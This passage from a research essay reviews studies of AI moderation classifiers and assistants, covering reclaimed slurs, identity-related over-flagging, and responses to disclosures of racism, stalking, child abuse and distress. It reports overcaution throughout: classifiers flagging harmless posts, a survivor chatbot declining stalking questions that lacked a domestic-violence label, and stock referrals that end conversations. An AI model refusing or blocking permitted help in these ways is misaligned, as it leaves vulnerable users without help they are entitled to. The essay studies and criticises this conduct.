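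Across all three slurs, the systems' κ ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation were right more than 59% of the time, and only when the prompt included definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use. Systems built for moderation did no better overall than general-purpose ones. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post and nearly every derogatory one as harmful. Llama Guard 3 often flagged reclaimed uses of the f-word and n-word, nearly always as hate, although its written definition of hate doesn't cover a Black author greeting a friend with the n-word, which demeans nobody.

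The systems agreed with annotators most on the b-word and least on the n-word, where κ was near zero or negative for almost every system. Chance and Chang conclude that the burden falls most heavily on Black users. That may well be right, but the annotators also agreed with each other most about the b-word and least about the n-word. When people barely agree, a majority of five or six is partly luck, and even an excellent classifier would often fail to match it. The comparison with Perspective is firmer evidence of unequal treatment because it uses the share of annotators who wanted a post reported, which doesn't depend on a majority vote.

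The models' written explanations also differed between slurs. When explaining why a use of the f-word was reclaimed, models mentioned LGBTQ people without being prompted. For the n-word, they referred vaguely to "communities" and seldom mentioned Black people until the prompt included an explanation of in-group use. Chance and Chang argue that the models have a much richer vocabulary for what a slur does to its target than for how a community uses it. The models are therefore short of hermeneutical resources, but this doesn't mean that a Black user who knows how she and her friends use the word lacks them too.

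Some of the results depend on how Chance and Chang converted the systems' outputs into labels. WildGuard classifies whether a user's request to an assistant is harmful, but the audit gave it tweets. Llama Guard 3 classifies whether text is unsafe. Chance and Chang counted a positive answer from either system as "derogatory", so the audit measures how well these systems do a task they were not designed for. They also say little about how Omni-Moderation, a service that returns scores, produced written reasons as well.

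The models are also fairly old. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four newer Chinese models in September 2026 on HateCheck, a set of short test sentences. All four scored above 95% when accuracy on hateful and harmless sentences counted equally. However, one of them, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people, compared with at most 3.6% for any other group, and 8 of those 13 errors involved reclaimed slurs. The results suggest that newer models make far fewer such errors, though sentences written for a test are probably easier to interpret than real posts.

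### Why adding a definition helped ShieldGemma

An obvious remedy is to tell the classifier about reclamation. Chance and Chang added a statement to ShieldGemma's hate speech policy that reclaimed language is not a violation. Its F1 score rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest improvement in the audit. F1 combines two kinds of error, and here it measures how well a system finds the reclaimed posts:

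F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

A hit is a reclaimed post that the system labels reclaimed. A false alarm is a derogatory post that it labels reclaimed, and a miss is a reclaimed post that it labels derogatory.

The improvement may not mean the system got better at telling the posts apart, because a system can also raise its F1 by calling more posts reclaimed. If 59 of every 100 posts are reclaimed, a system that ignores the text and calls a random 36% of all posts reclaimed would have an F1 of about 0.45. Calling a random 70% reclaimed would raise its F1 to about 0.64. Calling every post reclaimed would give 59 hits, 41 false alarms and no misses, for an F1 of 118/159, or about 0.74.

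Something similar seems to have happened to ShieldGemma. The new statement lowered its average violation score by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Reclaimed posts that had scored just above 0.5 fell below the threshold, and because ShieldGemma had been flagging too many posts, this corrected more errors than it caused. Scores didn't consistently fall more for reclaimed posts across different words, though the larger average fall might suggest that ShieldGemma could distinguish the two uses somewhat. For the n-word, scores fell by 0.15 for reclaimed posts and 0.13 for derogatory ones. For the b-word, they fell more for derogatory posts (0.05) than for reclaimed ones (0.02), perhaps because ShieldGemma already gave many of the reclaimed posts low scores.

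Among the other models, definitions improved F1 for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Gemma 2, but reduced it for Llama 3 and WildLlama, a small open model. Definitions also made the explanations more alike. Without them, models described reclaimed uses of the b-word as "playful" or "affectionate", but with definitions they repeated the prompt's terms, such as "pride" and "camaraderie", for all three slurs. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave the same kind of output whatever the prompt, so the audit could not test definitions on them.

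### Harmless text about other identities

Classifiers also flag text that contains no slur. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) repeated *HateBench*, a test of classifiers on machine-written text, with newer models. Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful samples about gay people and wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones, so about 85% of its flags on this group were mistakes. One of the wrongly flagged samples said that gay people are awesome.

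Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, measured this problem for nine identity groups and five moderation systems. They define speech suppression as a ratio:

suppression of a group = share of harmless text about the group that is flagged / share of all harmless text that is flagged

A value of 1 means the group is treated like everyone else. A moderation prompt that Anthropic published for its Claude models flagged about 8% of the harmless text in the study's collection of film plots, television summaries and similar material, but about 25% of the harmless text about men, a ratio of 2.96. For systems that return only scores, the researchers compared median scores instead.

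All five systems suppressed text about at least one group, and most groups were affected. Text about non-Christian religions fared badly throughout. But a dominant group often had the highest ratio for a given system. Men had the highest for OpenAI's flags on plots and similar text (5.05), and White people had the highest for Llama Guard on online comments (2.33). These results weaken the case for treating unequal flagging as evidence of marginalisation. Online comments fit the expected pattern better, with the marginalised group in each pair generally faring worse, except for race.

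The study's standard for "harmless" explains some of this. The researchers counted the plot of any film rated PG-13 or below as harmless, and many of the plots they considered wrongly flagged involved shootings or fights. Labeling a gunfight as violent is accurate, even if the film is rated PG-13. A high ratio for men could simply mean that films about men contain more gunfights.

The systems tended to flag text about disability as self-harm, text about non-Christian religions as hate, and text about sexual orientation, straight or gay, as sexual. If an assistant relied on such a classifier, a disabled user who wrote about her daily life might not only go without help but also be mistaken for someone at risk of self-harm and sent a crisis message.

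Training can remove some of these associations. OpenAI had trained its classifier on sentences that differ only in the group they name. On short test phrases of this kind, Proebsting and colleagues found almost no suppression for most groups, though the ratio was still 3.59 for LGBT people. Matched examples also reduced refusals, but in both cases the improvement may not extend to the way people write outside of tests.

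### Would a more lenient classifier let abuse through?

The statement that made ShieldGemma more tolerant of reclaimed slurs also lowered its scores for derogatory ones. Those derogatory posts insult people from the same groups that over-moderation silences.

How much abuse gets through depends on the classifier. In 2024, Hartmann and colleagues tested commercial services on 50,000 online comments, half of them toxic. Google's missed only 1.8% of the toxic comments but flagged 58.4% of the harmless ones. Amazon's missed 8.1% and flagged 7.5%. Amazon's service was better at telling the comments apart, not merely more lenient. It scored a random toxic comment higher than a random harmless one about 97% of the time, compared with 67% for Google's.

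Being strict about particular words also does little to protect against abuse that doesn't use them. Perspective missed 75.4% of a set of hateful statements, mostly without slurs.

Wang and Song found that models can also miss hate speech against some groups more often than others. They compared hateful sentences that differed only in the group named. Hy4, a model from Tencent, missed sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek's model missed them 4.4 points more often. The models' stated reason was often that hostility to women was personal. Hy4 classified "I really can't stand women like you" as dislike of one individual, but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech.

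Telling the models that hate speech includes abuse based on sex reduced the gaps only slightly, to 6.7 and 2.6 points, and neither change was statistically significant. The definition did not mention immigrants, and with it Hy4 missed more of the abuse aimed at them. Giving a model a definition therefore doesn't guarantee that it will protect a group better, and can make it protect a group less if the definition is poorly chosen.

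This supports using classifiers that distinguish better between uses of a word, rather than simply raising every threshold. It also supports giving blocking a lower priority where wrongly allowing a message would expose nobody else to abuse.

### From platforms to assistants

Developers use the same kinds of classifier for assistants as for platforms. Hartmann and colleagues and Proebsting and colleagues describe OpenAI's moderation service as a filter for ChatGPT. WildGuard, which flagged every reclaimed post, was designed for conversations with assistants. The tendency to treat a word as evidence of hate could therefore affect those conversations too.

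But wrongly allowing a slur is less dangerous in a chat with an assistant than on a platform, so there is less reason to block it. A hateful post on a platform may reach thousands of people, including its targets, while a slur that a user types to an assistant reaches nobody else unless someone copies it elsewhere. The case for caution is stronger when the user wants the assistant to write something for other people to read.

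An assistant can also have more context than a platform's classifier. A gay man asking for help with a speech for a friend's wedding may already have explained that the two of them have called each other the f-slur for twenty years. A classifier could use this information only if it read the whole conversation rather than just his latest message. But an assistant has to respond within seconds, so it can't refer a doubtful case to a human moderator as a platform can.

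Some researchers have tried to supply the missing context by guessing who the author is. *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (2026) describes a system that estimates whether a user is LGBTQ+ from their tweet and profile, then uses the estimate to detect reclaimed slurs in Italian and Spanish. The system did about as well as a strong one without this step. Chance and colleagues object that such guesses support surveillance. Letting users say who they are would be less intrusive but may not be enough. In their audit, Chance and Chang accompanied the definitions with an instruction to assume that the author belonged to the group, and the models still agreed poorly with annotators.

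These studies tested classifiers on posts, plots and isolated sentences, so they don't show how often an assistant blocks or misreads someone who uses a reclaimed slur in conversation. An assistant's developer may also set its classifiers to look for other dangers, such as help with weapons, and ignore slurs.

If an assistant regularly blocked reclaimed words, the wrong would best be called contributory injustice, because the speakers already have the words. Where members of a community disagree about a use, it is harder to show that the developer has refused to learn, because there is no single usage to learn. But this disagreement does not excuse flagging every use of a word, including uses that nearly everyone in the group considers friendly.

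The user could usually substitute an ordinary word for her group, or put an asterisk in the slur, as people do on social media to get past filters. But the substitute would often be imperfect. In the wedding speech, "my gay friend" would be accurate but would lose the joke and the twenty years behind it. She might also succeed with another assistant. Fasching and Lelkes compared seven moderation systems in *Model-Dependent Moderation* and found that the choice of system fundamentally changes what gets flagged as hate speech.

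The loss would be more lasting if users stopped using the word elsewhere. Chance and colleagues cite reports that Black users censor themselves online to keep their posts from being suppressed, which is close to what Dotson calls testimonial smothering. These users know that others would have understood them, and they can still use the word offline.

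## When users disclose racism, abuse or distress

In a disclosure, a person describes harm they have experienced or are still experiencing. Disclosures often contain the same words as abuse. A mother who reports that a neighbour shouted a slur at her son may quote the slur, and a survivor can hardly describe an assault without mentioning violence, so a system that reacts to particular words may block both. People also disclose things in such ordinary language that an assistant misses the disclosure and continues with the task, such as a recipe or homework. Much of the recent evidence is about this second failure.

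### Posts about racism

*People who share encounters with racism are silenced online* (2024) is a study of real posts from a social media platform for neighbours. Five widely used moderation algorithms disproportionately flagged posts as toxic when users described being the targets of racism. The algorithms came from major online platforms and included the newest language models of the time. Human users also disproportionately flagged these posts for removal.

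The algorithm results are now mainly of historical interest, since Wang and Song's tests suggest that newer models make fewer such mistakes. The human results are less likely to be out of date, because people's reactions don't change with each new model. They may also matter for assistants, whose training depends on human labellers and raters. A labeller who finds an account of racism divisive may mark it as toxic, and a rater may prefer an answer that plays it down. But this would need to be tested directly, because neighbours who flag a post are not paid raters with instructions.

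In a follow-up experiment, witnessing this kind of suppression gave Black Americans a worse view of the community and their place in it, so the harm can reach people who never posted anything. Carmita Wood's group came up with the term "sexual harassment" by comparing experiences, and people who feel unwelcome in a community are less likely to do that there. But the experiment measured how participants felt about the community, not what they could say or understand afterwards.

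It is unclear how much of this applies to assistants. Nobody else sees a refusal in a private chat unless the user shares it, so it can't discourage other people in the same way. But that privacy also means nobody else is there to object on the user's behalf, as a neighbour might when a post disappears.

The researchers also found that reframing the moderation guidelines reduced this silencing among people across the political spectrum. Users of Nextdoor, a neighbourhood app, had already complained in an online petition that its "murky" rules led to the silencing of Black voices, according to WLRN, a Florida public radio station. The success of the reframing suggests that some people flag accounts of racism because of how they understand the rules, and not only because of fixed hostility. Sap and colleagues' labellers likewise called fewer tweets offensive once they knew which dialect the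 tweets were in.

People who post about racism already have the concept they need. If a platform keeps removing their posts even though it knows how to prevent this, the wrong is best described as contributory injustice. The same would be true if a developer knew that its instructions to raters had this effect and didn't change them.

### Stalking questions and the right category

Tabassum, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe*, tested how assistants respond to people whose abusers use phones, trackers or online accounts to monitor and threaten them. They used a language model to extract 2,797 questions from ten years of posts on Reddit's stalking forum. In September 2025 they put 50 of these questions to GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two chatbots for survivors of domestic violence, HopeChat and Ruth. They used the public web interfaces,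 so a bad reply could have come from the model, a system prompt or a classifier.

The three general-purpose assistants and Ruth gave relevant answers to between 88% and 96% of the questions. HopeChat did so for 72%, and it declined questions about stalking and harassment that did not explicitly mention domestic violence. Its developers may have restricted it to its intended subject, so these refusals are weak evidence about safety tuning. Tabassum and colleagues also don't report how often it declined such questions.

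Even so, these refusals are closer to Wood's predicament than most are. A woman whose former husband follows her car may not think of it as domestic violence, especially if he has never hit her. HopeChat would help her only once she had called it domestic violence, and she might have come to the chatbot to find that concept. Joe, whose stalker is a stranger, could get help only by saying something false. This is the kind of gatekeeping that Clanchy criticises. A developer could avoid much of this by having the chatbot ask who is doing the stalking.

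Naming the right category is probably harder for some people than for others. *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection* (2026) notes that expectations about masculinity discourage men from seeking help, and that institutional responses underrepresent male survivors. A man whose wife tracks his phone may well assume that "domestic violence" refers to what happens to women.

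In another exchange from the study, a user asked about hidden cameras or trackers, and Claude suggested, before addressing the danger, that feeling watched might reflect a mental-health condition. Like Marge Sherwood, the user had stated her suspicion clearly, and the listener offered an explanation that placed the problem in her. Such disbelief is closer to testimonial injustice than to hermeneutical injustice. Some victims of stalking already avoid asking for help because they fear nobody will believe them, so a reply like this could do a lot of damage.

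Claude's suggestion has some merit, because some people who feel watched are having delusions, and developers now train assistants to recognise this. OpenAI reports that GPT-5's compliance with the company's rules on delusion, psychosis and mania rose from 27% to 93%. Such training could make an assistant more likely to mistake a stalking victim for someone who is ill, though nobody has traced Claude's reply to it. An assistant can't tell from one message whether a user is being stalked or having delusions. It can explain how to check for a tracker first, which is useful to a stalking victim and unlikely to do much harm to a user with delusions if the assistant then asks how she is coping.

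Such replies seem to have been rare, since Tabassum and colleagues describe explicit bias as uncommon. Their other examples are milder. Gemini assumed that one user was a child and advised the parents to speak. HopeChat told another user that an ex-partner might find her new account "especially if you haven't taken steps to protect your privacy".

Unsafe advice was more common than bias. Of the 250 replies, 19.6% gave advice that could endanger the user or destroy evidence. Claude, GPT-5 and Ruth, for instance, suggested unblocking an abuser on Facebook to recover old messages, without addressing the risk of renewed contact. HopeChat seemed to make fewer unsafe recommendations, partly because more than half of its replies contained no substantive technical guidance. A test that counted only dangerous advice would therefore overrate evasive chatbots.

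The study also looked at where users could turn if an assistant refused to help. Google returned a relevant page in its first ten results for 91% of the questions, but the first relevant page gave concrete instructions for only 8%. Reddit comments addressed 52% of the questions that had received comments, and hardly ever gave usable steps. Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini gave usable steps for 46% to 88% of questions. For this sort of help, another assistant would usually be a better substitute than a search engine or a forum.

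Search engines are also becoming harder to tell apart from assistants. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) points out that Gemini now answers questions in Google Search, and ChatGPT does so in Bing. A survivor who gives up on an assistant and searches instead may get her answer from the same model. The paper also reports a survey in which 114 survivors judged how actionable assistants' answers were. Their judgements are valuable, but an actionable answer, such as clear instructions for removing a tracker, can still leave a survivor unable to explain to a police officer why she is afraid.

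### Abuse by someone else is missing from safety categories

An assistant's developers need some way to label a disclosure before they can measure how the assistant responds to it. The researchers behind *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* therefore examined the category definitions in 17 safety classifiers, benchmarks and policies. They asked whether each definition described the model's output, the user's intentions or the user's own situation:

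| What the definition describes | Categories |
|---|---|
| The model's output | 104 |
| The user's intentions | 25 |
| The user's situation | 15 |
| Too vague to say | 30 |

Of the 15 categories about the user's situation, 10 concern harm that the AI system might do, such as making a child emotionally dependent on it. One concerns self-harm, two concern users giving away personal information, and two don't specify the source of the harm. None covers harm that another person is doing to the user.

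These lists include child abuse, but as something a model must not encourage or depict. Even KORA, a child-safety benchmark with a category called "Domestic Harm, Neglect & Home Instability", defines that category by what the model must not say. A classifier with such categories has no label for a child who is reporting abuse, so if a child writes that her uncle touches her, it can label her message as forbidden sexual content or give it no label at all.

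The count depends on some debatable coding. The researchers treated most of OpenAI's definitions as describing model output, although OpenAI also applies its classifier to what users write. Coding them differently still wouldn't produce the missing category. A more serious limitation is that developers may train an assistant to respond well to disclosures of abuse without giving them their own category in a classifier or benchmark. The audit shows that these classifiers and benchmarks don't measure how assistants handle such disclosures, but it doesn't show that assistants handle them badly.

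The researchers wrote five scripts, including the homework conversation in which a child asks whether being hit by someone drunk still counts, and submitted each to six consumer chatbots. They scored the 30 replies on a scale from ignoring the disclosure to asking an open, non-leading question about it, as trained interviewers of children do. No reply included such a question.

The chatbots did best when a child reported the abuse of a named friend and asked how to keep it secret. All six recognised the harm and refused to help conceal it. Only one of the 24 replies to the other four scripts reached the same level. However, the two researchers initially scored all six replies about the friend differently, and agreed only after discussion. Thirty replies are too few to estimate how often any chatbot fails, but the pattern is plausible because the friend's abuse was explicit, while the children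 who spoke of themselves mentioned the harm in passing and asked for nothing.

The top score goes to a question rather than a reply that tells the child she is being abused. An interviewer who names the abuse too early can influence what the child says next, and may be wrong about what happened. An open question lets her describe it in her own terms first. But someone who lacks a concept needs to hear it from somewhere, and Grok supplied one by saying plainly that being hit counts. An assistant could do both, by asking what happened and then answering the child's question.

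A classifier for disclosures of abuse would have trouble with ordinary complaints, since children often say a parent yelled at them. Suppose 1 in 200 such complaints involves abuse, and a classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Among 10,000 complaints, it would flag 45 of the 50 that involve abuse and 995 others, so only about 4% of its flags would be correct.

Deciding how to respond to a flagged message is at least as difficult as detecting it. The classifiers in the audit are built to block, filter or refuse, and blocking the message of a child who has finally mentioned abuse is worse than missing it. Telling a parent could be dangerous if the parent is the abuser. Passing every flag to child-protection services would overwhelm them, and would most harm the families they already serve worst. A wrong flag does much less harm if it only prompts the assistant to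 ask a gentle question.

These cases fit Fricker's account imperfectly. A child who doesn't know whether she is being abused lacks a concept she badly needs, and children have almost no say in how society defines abuse. But it is debatable whether that exclusion is unfair, since it is partly due to their immaturity. The assistant also contributes by omission, leaving the child as confused as before, and no evidence suggests that less safety tuning would make it more helpful.

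### Signs that come one at a time

Adults also mention their troubles in passing. Peart and colleagues worked with three community mental health support workers to test how assistants respond to this. They wrote a chat in which a user sends 21 messages about everyday tasks, such as what to cook with pasta and an egg. They then added five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, either all in the last message or spread through the chat, one every five messages. In the depression version, the signs include poor sleep and appetite and withdrawing from other people.

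The support workers had set a standard for each scenario, ranging from gently suggesting support to dealing with the danger before the task. The table shows how often each model's final reply met it:

| Model | Met the standard, signs together | Met the standard, signs spread out | At least suggested support, signs spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 91% |
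| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 57% |

Apart from the two Claude models, the assistants almost never met the standard when the signs were spread out. Grok 4.3 didn't acknowledge the distress at all in 57% of these chats, compared with 1% when the signs appeared together. The support workers expected nearly the same reply in both cases. A Claude model classified the replies, which could have biased the results towards Claude, but its classifications closely matched the first author's on a sample of 80.

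Peart and colleagues suggest that developers have concentrated on acute crises. A developer can write a rule for an explicit statement of suicidal intent, test it and defend it in court, but it is much harder to specify in advance what an assistant should do about five passing remarks. Laws in California and New York similarly require companion chatbots to refer users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm to crisis services, but don't cover distress that emerges indirectly. Joe had a similar problem with the police form.

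The emphasis on explicit crises could also affect some groups more than others, because people express distress in different ways. In an American survey that Peart and colleagues cite, men reported more anger attacks, substance misuse and risk-taking than women. When the researchers counted these alongside the standard symptoms, 33.3% of men and 30.6% of women met the criteria for depression, a difference that was not statistically significant. Women in a South Indian community often expressed distress as bodily complaints. An assistant that recognises only the textbook description, which draws little on these people's experiences, would probably miss many of them. The experiment can't show whether this happens, because the user always writes in English and in the voice of one young person.

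The results also don't show that the Claude models help people express themselves better. The standard measures how strongly a reply directs the user towards support, and a reply that does so more strongly than the support workers asked for still meets it. A model that began every reply with a warning to see a doctor would get a perfect score. Some users already complain about assistants that do something similar.

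### Crisis referrals

*Evaluating the Clinical Safety of LLMs* (2025) tested several models with a message from a woman who sometimes has bruises after fights with her husband. He says she is overreacting, but she knows how she got them. Most of the models responded with empathy. One told her she was not overreacting, and Llama's reply included the number of the National Domestic Violence Hotline.

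The husband has given the woman a concept, overreaction, that makes his violence look like her problem. This fits Falbo's account of distorting concepts, because the woman surely knows the word "violence" but may hesitate to use it. Telling her that she is not overreacting removes an obstacle to using the word. A hotline number is also useful, and a volunteer might tell her the same thing, but she would have to call first.

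An assistant can refer a user to a hotline and continue the conversation. Many of the complaints in *Even GPT Can Reject Me* were about stock replies that ended it. An assistant could instead give the number and then help the user work out what to say when she calls. Studies that only record whether a reply contains a hotline number can't distinguish this from a refusal.

How often assistants refer users to support depends heavily on what the users have said. When Peart and colleagues put all the signs of distress in one message, every model at least suggested support in 94% or more of the chats. In the stalking study, chatbots rarely referred people to specialised services, and the resources they did offer were often general educational material rather than a hotline, a shelter or a lawyer. The stalking study's method may explain part of the difference, because the researchers condensed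 each Reddit post into a short question, which removed much of the story that might have prompted a referral or a warmer reply.

The same limitation applies to their empathy scores, which were low. Nearly 90% of Ruth's replies received 1 or 2 out of 5. Since the National Domestic Violence Hotline now recommends Ruth, a survivor who follows a referral from one chatbot may end up talking to another that is less empathetic.

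Peart and colleagues cite research in which women stopped seeking further help after their doctors gave dismissive or judgmental replies. If a chatbot's canned referral has the same effect, it could stop users from telling other people what they experienced. But a doctor's dismissal may hurt more than a chatbot's, because patients may care what their doctor thinks. To establish the effect, researchers would have to follow users after a referral and find out whether they called the service, told someone else or gave up.

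According to *Problematizing content moderation by social media platforms*, scholars who study discussions of self-harm warn that social media moderation may suppress helpful conversations and make support harder to reach. But some conversations do harm. In Mental Health UK's poll, 11% of people who had used a chatbot for their mental health said it had given them harmful information about suicide, and 9% said it had triggered thoughts of self-harm or suicide. In the same poll, 20% believed a chatbot had helped them avoid a possible crisis. A developer who made assistants refuse to discuss suicide would prevent some of the harm but also lose some of these benefits.

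### Moderating therapy conversations

If moderation classifiers regularly blocked talk about distress, they would probably block a lot of therapy. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*, tested this with 258 transcripts of counselling by humans. An earlier study had rated 154 of the transcripts as high quality because the counsellor showed empathy and focused on the client's perspective. In the other 104, the counsellor mostly gave orders or potentially harmful advice.

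OpenAI's classifier flagged only 2% of the material as unsafe, and Google's ShieldGemma flagged 1%. This is good evidence that classifiers can allow discussion of painful subjects. An assistant that relied on either classifier could apparently hold most of these conversations without interruption. However, Kim and colleagues give only overall rates, which could be higher for transcripts about rape or suicide. They also did not test any assistants, which may decline a subject that the classifier allows.

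Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 28%. About 90% of its flags were for "Specialized Advice", a category that forbids specialised medical, legal or financial advice. Giving advice is part of a counsellor's job, so the classifier was applying a policy that doesn't suit these conversations. Without this category, it would have flagged about 3%, which is close to the other two. The high rate therefore has little to do with trauma or sex. The policy would still be a nuisance to a user who described a panic attack to an assistant that couldn't suggest a way to manage one.

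The researchers also checked whether the classifiers caught replies in which a counsellor was dismissive, aggressive or otherwise harmful. They report the share of harmful replies that each system flagged, along with its balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = (share of harmful replies flagged + share of other replies left alone) / 2

We can use these two figures to calculate the share of other replies that each system flagged by mistake. Llama Guard had a balanced accuracy of 0.5089 and flagged 0.3429 of the harmful replies, so it did not flag 2 × 0.5089 − 0.3429, or 67.5%, of the other replies, and wrongly flagged the remaining 32.5%. The last column below shows the result for each system. Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned a small Mistral model to recognise harmful replies.

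| System | Harmful replies flagged | Other replies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8.6% | 3.4% |
| ShieldGemma | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 34.3% | 32.5% |
| Fine-tuned Mistral | 51.4% | 35.0% |

Of the three commercial systems, Llama Guard flagged the largest share of harmful replies. But it flagged other replies almost as often, so flagging a third of all replies at random would have worked about as well. The fine-tuned model was somewhat better at separating harmful replies from the rest, but it missed almost half of the harmful ones and flagged more than a third of the others.

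These percentages may rest on a small number of cases, since ShieldGemma's 2.86% and Llama Guard's 34.29% match 1 and 12 out of 35. It is also somewhat unfair to expect these systems to catch a dismissive counsellor, because their policies cover things like hate, violence and sexual content. A counsellor who tells a grieving client to pull himself together breaks none of those rules, so the classifier has no category for what went wrong, as with the child who reports abuse.

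### Blocking too much and noticing too little

An assistant can block too many disclosures and still miss danger. Adjusting one classifier's threshold roughly trades one mistake for the other, but Llama Guard's results for therapy show that a classifier can make both often if it can't tell which disclosures signal danger.

The two mistakes can also come from different parts of an assistant. Suppose a woman asks for help with a budget. She mentions that her husband keeps her bank card, then that he reads her messages, and later that she isn't allowed to see her sister. No classifier flags these messages, and the assistant misses the pattern and just writes the budget. The next day she describes in plain, accurate terms what he did to her in bed, and a classifier for sexual content blocks the message.

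She might reasonably conclude that she should use the mild words. If she then tells a housing officer only that her husband is strict about money, she will have much the same trouble as Wood did with the benefits official. Nobody has shown that assistants lead users to this conclusion, but the two errors together seem more likely to do so than either alone.

The errors also need different remedies. A developer can reduce blocking with a better classifier, or with more training examples in which survivors describe violence and the assistant helps them. Neither would have made the assistant notice the bank card. Developers would have to train it to connect remarks made far apart and ask about them, which is itself a form of safety tuning.

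## Default explanations and suggested wording

An assistant can influence what a user says without refusing anything. Suppose a woman tells an assistant that she has cried every night since her employer gave her job to a younger man. The assistant might treat this as depression, discrimination, a betrayal of her loyalty or a result of weak employment law. All four could be true, but each would lead her to seek help from a different place, respectively a doctor, a tribunal, her old boss or a political campaign. If she hasn't yet decided how to think about it, she may adopt whichever explanation the assistant gives.

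The assistant can also replace words she already has. If she asks it to tidy up a letter, it may change "they threw me out" to "my role came to an end". An autocomplete tool offers the rest of a sentence before she writes it, and she can accept it with one keystroke. By Fraser's test, such changes matter when they lead the reader to a different conclusion. A benefits official who reads that a role "came to an end" may assume she agreed to leave.

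### Trans people as a legal or medical subject

In October 2026, QueerAF, a British non-profit outlet for LGBTQ readers, published an investigation into how AI assistants describe trans people. Parsons (2026), in *Revealed*, reports that the outlet asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 168 questions and collected 504 answers. The questions covered trans history, safety, policy, healthcare, politics and personal experience. QueerAF's *In the 'room of one' that AI chats create* (2026) adds that the researcher, Chloe Turner, created four personas based partly on questions and concerns from more than 180 readers.

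The main finding was that 94% of the answers contained at least one legal or medical term. Legal terms included the Equality Act and court rulings, and medical ones included the NHS and diagnostic language. This is a low bar, because an answer with one passing reference to the NHS counts the same as an answer entirely about clinics. Long answers will usually clear it. If each sentence had an independent 15% chance of containing such a term, the share of 17-sentence answers with at least one would be:

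1 − (1 − 0.15)^17 ≈ 94%

Some of the questions were also about policy or healthcare, which a good answer can't discuss without mentioning law or medicine. Others were partly scientific, such as why some people are transgender. All three assistants mentioned biological factors when QueerAF asked this, but they would probably do the same if asked why some people are left-handed. Asking matched questions about other groups would show how much of the 94% is specific to trans people.

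According to QueerAF, someone who asks what "non-binary" means may get a paragraph on the legal definition of biological sex, which is little help to a person who wants to know whether the word describes them. One of Turner's personas, Maureen, has a child who has just come out as trans. The school says the child must use either the toilets for the sex recorded at birth or a separate one, and Maureen asks whether this is normal. Gemini replied that it was "completely normal" and suggested that she make sure the separate toilet was practical "rather than raising an objection to the rule itself". But "normal" can mean common, lawful or acceptable, and Maureen may have been asking whether the rule was fair, which Gemini's reply treats as settled.

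QueerAF's *Understand the LGBTQIA+ news* (2026) says its staff strongly suspected that the assistants would give largely transphobic information, but they found that the answers tended to set transphobic and progressive views side by side. QueerAF rated four in five answers fully accurate and found nothing acutely harmful in two thirds. The outlet opposes generative AI and launched a membership drive alongside the findings, so it had some interest in an alarming headline. Its account is more credible because it also published the reassuring figures.

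*Transphobia is in the Eye of the Prompter*, a study of two popular models, similarly found that the models gave pro-trans answers even to highly transphobic questions, though some answers were themselves highly transphobic. Northeastern University (2026) reports that the researchers took 825 questions from Quora, and that the models had particular trouble describing trans medical issues accurately. If assistants give medical explanations by default, those may be the explanations they are most likely to get wrong.

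Medical language helped Wendy Sanford, and a trans user who wants treatment needs medical terms to ask for it. But a user who only ever reads about diagnoses and court rulings may not come across the ways trans people describe their own lives. This risk is similar to the crowding out that Falbo describes. QueerAF's investigation showed that assistants often use these legal and medical terms, but it did not test what readers understood afterwards.

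It is also unclear whether safety tuning is responsible. Parsons attributes the framing to training data that repeats the narratives of the British media, which would explain the frequent references to court cases. Tuning is a more plausible cause of the tendency to present both sides. When asked about the danger that trans women pose to other women in public toilets, Claude replied that the risk was "statistically negligible", then called access to toilets one of the most contested debates in the country. Training a model to be even-handed about politics could produce such an answer, but British newspapers often cover the subject in the same way, so a model could also have learned the tendency from them.

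### ADHD and the hopeful ending

A medical term gives many adults with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) an explanation they had been missing. Zhang (2025), in *Unheard and Misunderstood*, observes that people in online ADHD communities repeatedly write "My life finally makes sense!" after years of thinking they were lazy. Zhang's study is one of three small, exploratory bachelor's theses on ADHD and language models that students at Delft University of Technology completed in June 2025.

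Zhang asked GPT-4o to write first-person accounts of life with ADHD for six invented people, and compared the accounts with Reddit posts. GPT-4o's accounts usually described a problem, explained it in clinical terms and ended with a lesson learned. One Reddit user had spent ten years asking for an evaluation and was furious about it. A 52-year-old in GPT-4o's accounts, also diagnosed late, called the diagnosis "bittersweet" and felt hopeful. Another Reddit user blamed trouble at work on colleagues who made false complaints, while the workers in GPT-4o's accounts blamed their own wandering attention.

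That last difference is the most relevant to hermeneutical injustice. If an assistant attributes all of a worker's difficulties at work to her symptoms, it may keep her from seeing that her colleagues are treating her badly. But GPT-4o was inventing these people, so it hadn't been given facts such as a ten-year wait or a false complaint that it could leave out. A real user would supply such facts, and the test doesn't show whether the model would keep them. People who post on Reddit may also be angrier than most people with ADHD.

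Zhang looked for unnamed experiences in GPT-4o's output and found none. Zhang attributes this to models being able to describe only what people have already named. A simpler explanation is that the prompts were about ADHD, so they already supplied the name. To test whether the model can supply a missing name, a researcher would have to describe the symptoms without mentioning ADHD.

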